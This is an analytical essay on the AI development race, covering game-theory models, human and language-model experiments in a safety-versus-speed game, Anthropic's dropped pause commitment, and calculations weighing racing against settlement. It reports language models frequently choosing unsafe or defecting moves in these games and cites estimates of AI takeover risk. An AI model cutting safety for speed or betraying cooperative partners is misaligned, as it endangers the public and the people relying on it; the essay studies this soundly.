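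Cheaper compute can also help or harm. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. They use the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of an aligned system over an equally capable unaligned one. The odds of avoiding disaster rise with spending on safety, according to an exponent α, but making a system safe becomes harder as its performance improves. Performance itself rises with spending according to an exponent β, and θ measures how much a gain in performance sets safety back. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of

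c^(α − θβ).

If α = β = 0.5 and a developer quadruples all its spending, its odds of avoiding disaster improve by about 40% when θ is 0.5 but fall by about 30% when θ is 1.5. Cheaper compute therefore makes equally matched developers safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second. Nobody knows θ for advanced AI, and it may well differ between products. Safety and performance may go together in self-driving cars, for example, because customers will not buy a car that crashes.

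Jensen and colleagues also ask what happens if only one developer gets subsidized compute. A very large subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as one likes, because no rival can keep up and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. A modest subsidy can make disaster more likely, even when it goes to the developer that is somewhat more worried about safety, partly because its rivals may take less care in order to keep up. These results come from solving the model on a computer for many combinations of assumptions, so they are weaker than proofs. The result about large subsidies also assumes that once its rivals have dropped out, the winner gains nothing by having better AI sooner.

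### How many labs, and how well supplied

Labs in Gan's model race harder when there are more competitors. With two labs, each spends 11% of its compute on capability research, the takeoff lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four or five labs, the share reaches the 95% limit, the takeoff lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81%. These figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger of its own if every lab keeps to the same speed. If each extra lab does add danger, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises with each lab added, up to five.

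Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion for firms that share a fixed pool of resources, and it also holds for most races in the 2013 model. Gan extends it to labs that supply their own compute. Polborn's earlier model is an exception.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size and to lose when it is above that size, though they race anyway. The effect of extra resources on risk changes direction at the same point. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because each firm can put more into precautions as well as speed. Many proposals for regulating AI would restrict compute, which could do harm in that case.

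Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also encourage private firms to take more care. But if only two or three well-supplied labs remained, very few people would control the AI they built, and the winner could stage a coup more easily.

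## Whether people, AI agents and companies cut safety when they race

In the models of the race, what competitors do follows from their assumed aims and beliefs. Researchers have also watched people and AI systems play simplified races, and AI companies' documents offer some evidence about the real race.

### A game about speed

Most of these tests are based on a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is faster but can cause a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. The probability of a setback is p for a developer that never works safely, and it falls in proportion to how often the developer does.

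Suppose that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and that the prize for finishing first is far larger than all other income. Payoffs are measured per unit of time and scaled so that a safe player who wins outright earns 1. Two safe players share the prize and earn 0.5 each. Two unsafe players also share it, but they finish sooner, so each earns 0.75 × (1 − p). When an unsafe player meets a safe one, the unsafe player earns 1.5 × (1 − p) and the safe player earns nothing.

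Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones once p is above 1/3. But Han and colleagues assume that players copy whoever is more successful, and recklessness can succeed at much higher risks. Against an even mix of rivals, unsafe play does better as long as

(1 − p) × (1.5 + 0.75) > 0.5 + 0, or p < 0.78.

When the risk is between 33% and 78%, reckless play spreads even though everyone would do better if all played safe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma up to about 67%. Above that, it is a trust dilemma, because a player does best to play safe against a safe rival but still gets nothing by playing safe against an unsafe one.

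Han and colleagues think that regulating safety would do harm when the chance of a setback is below 33%, because the players gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks. This doesn't count harm to people outside the race. They also find that careful players can come to dominate when the prize is far enough away, because the small gains along the way then matter more than finishing first.

### How people played it

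In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a version of this game online. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

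Players also earned a little each round. Each got 1 unit if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which cost that player everything earned in the game. The probability was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had moved unsafely. These rules give the following expected payoffs for one player in a nine-round race:

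| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe, against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Always making the unsafe move is a terrible strategy at the highest risk, but a single unsafe move is very tempting at every risk level because a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize.

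Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no clear difference. Each player also chose among six gambles before the race, and these choices did not predict who would play unsafely.

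The extra recklessness in the 10% group is less certain than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in recklessness is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

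Theory predicts a much stronger response to risk than people show. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when players in Fernández Domingos and Han's own evolutionary model reliably copy successful strategies, they make unsafe moves 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60%, and only 2% at 90%. The model comes close to real behaviour only if players copy them much less reliably and often try strategies at random.

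### Following a reckless rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's last move. The odds that a player would move unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This looks like retaliation or fear of being left behind, but some pairs may have been more reckless than others. In a separate regression that allows for such differences, the link is less than half as strong and narrowly misses statistical significance.

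Players who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later, though this link was weaker.

The evidence that falling behind makes players act unsafely is shaky, even though the paper's title emphasizes it. When both players had just moved safely, the one who was behind was more likely to move unsafely next, but this result is barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. Among players who had just moved unsafely against a safe rival, those who were behind were slightly less likely to move unsafely next.

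The rules also gave trailing players a special reason to move unsafely. Setbacks hit only winners, so a player too far behind to catch up risked nothing with unsafe moves and earned more each round. Weak teams in the 2013 model take risks for a similar reason.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that racing makes people less careful than they would be alone. A control group working toward a fixed prize with no opponent would help test this.

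### How language models played it

Companies increasingly let AI agents act on their behalf, so it matters whether the agents would cut safety too. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. For people, it was 56%.

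The models also differed in how they played. GPT-5-nano was about equally cautious at every risk level. Gemini 3 Flash always moved unsafely at a maximum risk of 10% and did so about half the time at 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always moved unsafely at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The rival's last move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's next move, as it did for people.

A model could match the human average without playing like people. GPT-5.4-nano came closest, but about half its games fit none of the common patterns that Pham and colleagues found. People's games covered all 11 patterns, while most models' games covered only a few.

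Instructions could matter more than the incentives in the game. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models made unsafe moves. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results are weak evidence on whether a more crowded race is more dangerous.

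It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each move, its unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, though the margins of error overlap.

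Qwen's choices also shifted with wording that should have made no difference. Pham and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the game through several stories. Some stories changed how the model played, but only when P meant safe. The seven larger models may well follow the game better, but without the same checks, a low rate of unsafe moves is weak evidence that a model is being careful.

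### Dilemmas with a story attached

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 models on a wider range of choices. They used a language model to turn catalogued AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each structured as a standard game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits.

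Each model played both sides. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the rate at which both sides cooperated averaged 47%, from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the trust dilemmas, the models reached the best outcome 57% of the time. That is a poor result, because a player in a trust dilemma gains nothing by betraying a rival who cooperates. GPT-5.2 did worse in the trust dilemmas (31%) than in the prisoner's dilemmas (59%). If governments behaved the same way, convincing them that an AI race is a trust dilemma would not be enough to stop it.

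The stories made a large difference here too. When Cobben and colleagues removed them and showed the models only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The cooperation in the original scenarios therefore came partly from how the stories described the stakes.

Cobben and colleagues also tested ways to improve the results with six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games. Promises could make results worse, as in Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the models could exchange messages and to 38% when they could sign contracts, because a model that expected the other to swerve often drove straight.

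The 15 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast came out at about the same time and behaved in opposite ways, so how a developer trains a model probably matters at least as much as how capable it is.

### Who pays for a setback

In the experimental race, a reckless winner can ruin only itself. The game therefore tests whether people cut safety to go faster when they alone bear the risk, not how they respond to a catastrophe that would also destroy their rival.

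Making the setback hit both players might change less than expected. In a nine-round race, a careful player who loses by half a step keeps about 9 units, while the winner gets about 110 if there is no setback. If a setback stands for disaster, the enmity in this game is about 0.92, so losing safely is almost as bad as disaster. The winner's setback could take only those 9 units from the loser, so a selfish player would have little reason to behave differently. Han and colleagues also find that their main results stay the same when the racers share the damage.

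Real rivals may have much more to lose after coming second, including their lives, and may care about people outside the race. Both are reasons to be more cautious than the game encourages, but an experiment with a £2 prize cannot show how much more.

### What the companies say about pressure

In July 2026, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said the world lacks tools to pace the whole frontier and asked for government help in building them. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing such tools without waiting for the US government.

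Some of these people help set the pace of their companies, so they know the pressure first-hand. They also have a reason to emphasise it, because it makes their speed look like a problem for somebody else to solve. The statement doesn't name any test or safeguard that a company dropped to keep up.

In the first version of its safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

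Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise because it expected this pressure, before any rival had used a pause to get ahead.

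When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition. It said that it had become hard to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, and that some of the safeguards it had promised might be impossible for one company to build.

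The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, notes that the company had already warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But it is no longer obliged to pause, and that obligation mattered most when pausing would be expensive.

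The same policy also provides some evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top". Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, at what it considers a reasonable cost. Competitors seem willing to copy a safety practice that costs them little, but keeping the promise to pause could have cost much more.

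### Promises that depend on rivals

The 2026 policy replaces the general promise with commitments that apply in particular competitive situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could double the pace of AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
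| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to spend a lead on safety. The second resembles a strategy in Han and colleagues' game, where a player begins by acting safely and then copies the rival's last move. But that player trusts the rival at first, whereas Anthropic wants strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are careful. If there were four competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all four did would be 41%.

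None of the three commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is where the 2013 model predicts the fewest precautions and where a promise to pause would be most useful. Anthropic kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors in the version that took effect in July 2026.

The policy does make some of this reasoning public. If Anthropic judges that the industry's AI poses a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs in a risk report. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report.

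### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of racing would require knowing how careful the same companies would have been without rivals, which nobody can observe. Comparing Anthropic's policies from 2023 and 2026 does not help much, because its models, the available tests, the political climate and the competition all changed over that period.

It is uncertain whether racing reduces or increases some precautions. A company with no rivals would have more time to test its models and could pause for longer. But it would have less reason to fear losing customers and staff to a safer competitor, and perhaps less money for safety research if investors were not funding a race. The employees' statement and Anthropic's change of policy suggest that competition makes long pauses harder, but they are much weaker evidence about easier precautions, such as filters against misuse, which companies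 have adopted while racing.

Dated internal records would be better evidence. They could show whether a company tests a model for less time when a rival is about to release one, and whether managers cancel safety work because of the rival's upcoming release or because the work has stopped being useful.

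## How large the loss is beside the gain from winning

Nobody has measured how much danger racing adds, but we can work out what each estimate would mean for a faction that wants to win. The calculation below extends the scoring that Armstrong and colleagues use, in which a faction's own safe victory is worth 1, a rival's 1 − e, and a disaster 0. They do not compare racing with a settlement, and the numbers in the main example are illustrative.

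### Racing compared with an agreed share

Suppose a faction wins the race with probability p, and the world avoids catastrophe with probability S_R, whoever wins. Racing is then worth

S_R × [1 − (1 − p)e].

This is the earlier formula for evenly matched teams with p in place of 1/n, and the bracket is again what the faction can expect if nothing goes wrong. Now suppose the rivals hold back and agree on a division that gives this faction a share x of the future. The world survives with probability S_C. If the faction values every part of the future equally, settling is worth

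S_C × [1 − (1 − x)e].

The two brackets look alike because such a faction values half the future as much as a 50% chance of all of it. Any difference between the brackets comes from the size of the share, and the rest comes from survival.

Suppose two evenly matched full enemies (p = 0.5, e = 1) have a 60% chance of survival if they race and a 90% chance if they settle. Racing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to each, and an equal split is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the conflict cost is 0.15. Settling for any share above one third is better for either side than racing.

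Less hostile factions could accept even less. At an enmity of 0.5, racing is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. A settlement that gave the faction nothing at all would be worth 0.9 × 0.5, which is also 0.45. For any enmity above zero, the break-even share is

x = kp − (1 − k)(1 − e)/e,

where k is S_R divided by S_C. The part before the minus sign is the share that a full enemy would need, and the rest is the reduction that a milder faction could accept for the sake of survival. If x is negative, the faction would rather hand over everything than race.

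The same calculation gives the rival's smallest acceptable share. For two full enemies, the smallest acceptable shares are kp and k(1 − p), which add up to k whatever the odds. In the example, a favourite with a 90% chance of winning needs 60% of the future and its rival needs about 7%, which leaves a third to bargain over. Forethought found that the gains from a deal shrink as the odds become lopsided, but it was describing gains that came from dislike of risk. The gains here come from avoiding a catastrophe that would ruin the favourite too, so lopsided odds alone don't shrink them. They would still shrink if a favourite far ahead of its rival took more care, as it does in the 2013 model.

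### The loss set against certain victory

To compare this loss with the prize, imagine that a full enemy could turn the same race into a certain win without changing the danger. It would gain (1 − p)S_R. If a settlement would have given it a share equal to its chance of winning, its conflict cost is p(S_C − S_R). At even odds, the cost divided by the gain is

S_C/S_R − 1.

In the example this ratio is 0.5, so each side loses half as much by racing instead of settling as it would gain from certain victory. The table applies the same formula to other estimates of survival, including two from the model of racing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The last column also assumes even odds.

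| Estimate | Survival if racing | Survival if restrained | Loss divided by gain | Share that a certain winner should accept | Enmity below which even a zero share beats racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | 85% | 100% | 0.18 | 85% | 0.26 |
| Gan, lower risk | 75% | 96.2% | 0.28 | 78% | 0.36 |
| Worked example | 60% | 90% | 0.5 | 67% | 0.5 |
| Gan, higher risk | 25% | 94.2% | 2.8 | 27% | 0.85 |

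In the bottom row, each side loses nearly three times as much from racing as it would gain from certain victory. Even a faction that was sure to win should give up that victory in exchange for just over a quarter of the future. In the top row, the same faction should refuse any share below 85%.

The bottom row depends on an assumed 75% risk from racing, and on a common rule so strict that development nearly stops. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a similar range, from a 7% risk of AI takeover under the most favourable plan to 75% with almost no dedicated safety effort. Those figures would make the ratio 2.7. But the plans differ in how much effort people put into safety, and racing is only one reason that effort might be low. If every lab in Gan's model spent 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of survival would be 46.4% with racing and 95.9% under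 the common rule, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1.

The ratio also depends on the number of competitors. Gan's model has three labs, so each starts with a one-in-three chance of winning instead of one in two. Certain victory would then add more to what a lab can expect, and the ratio in the bottom row would halve to about 1.4.

No faction can guarantee victory, so the gain from certain victory is more than a faction could expect from trying harder to win. A faction that worked hard might raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. In the worked example, that would gain it 0.06, less than half of the 0.15 it loses by racing instead of settling.

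The share that a faction certain of winning should accept depends on the assumption that it can win only at racing speed. A faction far enough ahead to slow down and still win could have both the safety and the whole prize. Aschenbrenner hopes a two-year lead would allow this, but no faction in a close race is that far ahead.

### Settlement and surrender

A large conflict cost is a reason to settle, but it may not be a reason to give in. A full enemy places no value on a rival's victory, however safely the rival achieves it. Dropping out would reduce that faction's expected value from 0.30 to zero, even if it raised the chance of survival from 60% to 90%.

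At lower enmity, yielding can beat racing, as the last column of the table shows. This assumes that the rival is as careful after its opponent yields as it would be under the settlement. In the worked example, racing and yielding are both worth 0.45 to a faction with an enmity of 0.5 when yielding brings 90% survival. If the rival hurried on anyway and survival rose only to 80%, yielding would be worth 0.40.

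Gan calculates what happens when only one of three labs cuts its research to the level that the common rule would set. Its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three. By the model's formulas, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%.

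In this model, each losing lab still gets a quarter of what the winner gets, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. If a safe victory is worth 1 and there is no penalty for taking time, racing is worth about 0.13 to each lab, holding back alone is worth 0.11 to the lab that does it, and the common rule is worth 0.47 to each. So a lab can lose slightly by holding back alone and still gain much more from a rule that also binds its rivals.

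How hostile a faction should be depends partly on what it hopes for. The forum essay *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* tentatively predicts that most people would live fairly well in a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, though its author prefers an American lead. A government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech, although authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when secure. The author also expects such a future to miss most of the value it could have had, because moral progress depends on a freedom to disagree that the party would not allow.

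These two judgments lead to very different enmities. Someone who cares mainly about ordinary welfare might consider the rival's future 80% as good as their own, which gives an enmity of 0.2. In the worked example, that person would prefer outright surrender to a race. Someone who cares about reaching the best possible future might consider the rival's future only 10% as good, which gives an enmity of 0.9. They would need about 30% of the future, nearly as much as a full enemy would. One commenter objects that the essay wrongly treats the values of today's Chinese leaders as permanent, although the leadership's outlook has changed several times in the past century. Anyone who expects a Chinese victory to leave room for further change would therefore have a lower enmity.

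The essay also expects a leading Chinese project to put less effort into preventing an AI takeover. Survival would then depend on who won. This would not matter to a full enemy, but it would give a milder faction another reason to win or to help its rival with safety.

### When half the future is not worth half

All these calculations assume that the value of a share to a faction is proportional to the share's size. Many people would value the first part of a share more than the rest. A country that wanted security and prosperity for its own citizens, for example, might get most of what it wanted from a tenth of the available resources. If value grows with the square root of the share, a full enemy in the worked example should accept any share above 11%, instead of 33%.

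That curve is steeper than the one in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which is taken from research on how people value extra years of life. If a faction valued resources the way people value extra years, its break-even share would be about 23%.

If value instead grows with the square of the share, as it does for the agent in Tomasik's example of a single happy brain, each side needs at least 58% of the future to do as well as it would by racing. They can't both get that much, since the two shares would add up to more than 100%. An equal split is worth only 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23, to each side, compared with 0.30 for racing. If the rivals could trust each other to accept the result, developing AI carefully and drawing lots for the whole future would be worth 0.45 to each.

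Even these factions are willing to divide the future if the danger is great enough. With the survival chances in the bottom row of the table, an equal split is worth 0.24 to each of them, while racing is worth 0.13.

### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

So far, a catastrophe has been no worse for a full enemy than losing the race. In Roussel and colleagues' model of two states, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control of the AI is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, and W = 1 means the winner takes everything.

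As before, this has the same effect as lowering the enmity, here to W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is four times as bad as victory is good, the enmity is 0.2, and in the worked example surrender is clearly better than racing.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses between racing, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and pausing, which removes the danger but slows it down. Four situations can result. In *harmony*, both states pause. In *pre-emption*, both race. *Trust* is the trust dilemma. In *subversion*, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard uses the pause to race past it.

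For evenly matched states in a race that strongly rewards speed, their formulas give pre-emption when C is below about 1.6 (enmity above 0.39), and the states race. They give harmony when C is above 8.9 (enmity below 0.10), and the states pause. Between those values they give trust, where whether the states race or pause depends on what each expects the other to do.

Subversion requires one state to be ahead of the other. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both raced or both paused. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Both states race when C is below about 1, and both pause when C is above about 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

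Roussel and colleagues find that pausing is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. This uncertainty works like the luck that Emery-Xu and colleagues added to the 2013 model. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds superintelligence. Doubling the uncertainty lowers a lone racer's chance of winning from 82% to 68%, and evenly matched states then both pause once C is above about 2.2.

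Their "pause" is also milder than the moratorium they argue for. Two states that pause still finish the race, and the winner still takes its full advantage. The model therefore shows when states might agree on precautions, but not whether they would share that advantage or give it up.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and that this would move the world toward a stable moratorium. They point to warnings from leading researchers, to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park in 2023, and to a poll that year in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but most of it is about whether a catastrophe might happen, while C measures how bad it would be compared with losing. A government could become more afraid of both AI and a rival's victory.

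### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% mainly on *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Three versions of a question about human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, produced median answers of 5% or 10%. The averages were higher, between 14.4% and 19.4%, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Roussel and colleagues also cite an earlier survey that put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%, but a bad outcome need not be a catastrophe. The 15% does not estimate how much racing adds to the risk.

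Researchers were not asked in any of these questions to compare a race with restraint. Their answers presumably assume some competition and include some risk that would remain without it. If careful development still carried a 10% risk, avoiding a race would raise the chance of survival only from 85% to 90%. The loss from racing would then be about 6% of the gain from certain victory, instead of 18%.

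In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, if any change in pace affected every project equally. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The researchers thus disagreed about whether a slowdown would help, even one that applied to everyone. Their answers might be different now, because AI progress has since accelerated.

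The survey also measures small probabilities only roughly. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. They mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked.

Changing the 15% has a surprising effect in Roussel and colleagues' model. The table shows what their formulas give for evenly matched states when the winner takes everything.

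| Risk from racing | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 15.8 |

A more dangerous race makes mutual restraint possible at a lower C. But it also makes states less willing to pause alone, because in the model greater risks always bring greater speed. If a race with a 25% risk were no faster than one with a 15% risk, the threshold for mutual restraint would fall to about 0.6 and the threshold for pausing alone to about 4.2. The effect of a more dangerous race therefore depends on whether the danger comes from how much speed states gain by taking risks, or from technology that is hard to control at any speed.

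### What waiting costs

Roussel and colleagues count only one downside of a pause, a worse chance of winning. A settlement that delays advanced AI also delays its benefits, and some people will die waiting for them. Bostrom calculates this loss for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has about 40 years left. If aligned superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, that average would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

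This figure assumes that the 1,400th year of life is as valuable as the first and that the only alternative to launching now is never launching, so it is not an acceptable level of risk. If medicine added 20 years instead of 1,360, the threshold would drop to 33%. The choice between a race and a settlement is usually between launching sooner and launching later, and that comparison favours waiting much more.

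Bostrom assumes 40 remaining years of life, so about 2.5% of living people die each year. If a settlement takes t years longer than a race, a fraction exp(−t/40) of people now alive will live to see the result. For someone who cares only about these people, the settlement in the worked example is better than a race if it takes up to 16 years longer. The limit is about 6.5 years if the chance of survival is 85% with a race and 100% with a settlement, and 53 years if the chances are 25% and 94.2%. In the last case, Gan's common rule would take only about four years longer than the race.

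But a delay can be worthwhile as a whole and still be too long, since the last few months may add very little safety. Bostrom therefore looks for the point at which further waiting would cost more lives than it saved. If the initial risk is P, ordinary mortality is m per year and would fall to m₁ after a successful launch, and safety work reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, the best delay is

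t = (1/r) × ln[P(m + r)/(m − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With a 15% initial risk and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is zero. If safety work halves the risk each year, it is a little over two years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has a table of such results for life expectancy alone. With an initial risk of 80%, the best delay is about 14 years at the slower rate of progress and under five years at the faster one.

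Gan's common rule already includes a similar allowance of 0.0025 a month for the labs' impatience. Replacing it with an allowance for the deaths of people now alive would hardly change the rule, because ordinary mortality of 2.5% a year is about 0.0021 a month.

Bostrom argues that old, ill or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. In the worked example, a leader with eight years left to live who cared only about living to see the result would accept a delay of only about three years, compared with 16 for the average person. An ageing ruler could therefore be reluctant to join a settlement that delays launch.

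Some people alive today don't want to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that the race will kill him before he turns 65.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and says in an opening note to the online version that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors. If people who could live in the future count as much as those alive now, a few years of delay matter very little compared with even a small increase in the chance of survival. The risk Bostrom considers is also specifically death, and he thinks a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Someone could therefore accept a higher risk of losing control than these sums suggest, but only if they cared about staying alive and not about who shapes the future.

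Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Development might move to secret military programmes, computing power might pile up and make progress more explosive once the pause ended, or a temporary halt might become permanent. These dangers lower the chance of survival under restraint, so the comparison should use a lower survival rate than a perfectly run settlement would give. If a badly run settlement raised survival only from 60% to 65%, the conflict cost in the worked example would fall from 0.15 to 0.025, and a delay of more than about three years would cancel the benefit for people now alive.

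He advises moving quickly toward AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully. He expects safety work to be most productive just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years.

A close race leaves little time for such a pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a front-runner using up its lead this way, but he thinks the current lead is only a few months, and he is unsure who holds it. He suggests that if the United States and China were level when dangerous systems were about to arrive, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres were idle.

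## Whether a shared danger is enough to make rivals hold back

A suspension like the one Bostrom describes would last only if each side preferred holding back as long as the other did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, argues that even a very large shared danger would not produce that preference. It seems natural to expect otherwise, since fear of nuclear war has made nuclear powers careful with one another.

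### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

In Tan's model, either of two players can deploy a powerful AI at a cost of I. With probability π the AI works and is worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, a player that deploys can expect

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and a player that lets its rival deploy can expect

−(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels when the player compares them. Deploying is better for the player whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

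For example, let V be 100, I be 10, D be 1,000 and π be 80%. A player that deploys expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and one that lets its rival deploy expects −200, so deploying is better by 70. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the figures would be −330 and −400, and the difference would still be 70.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the values of V at which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the example, this region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 512.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

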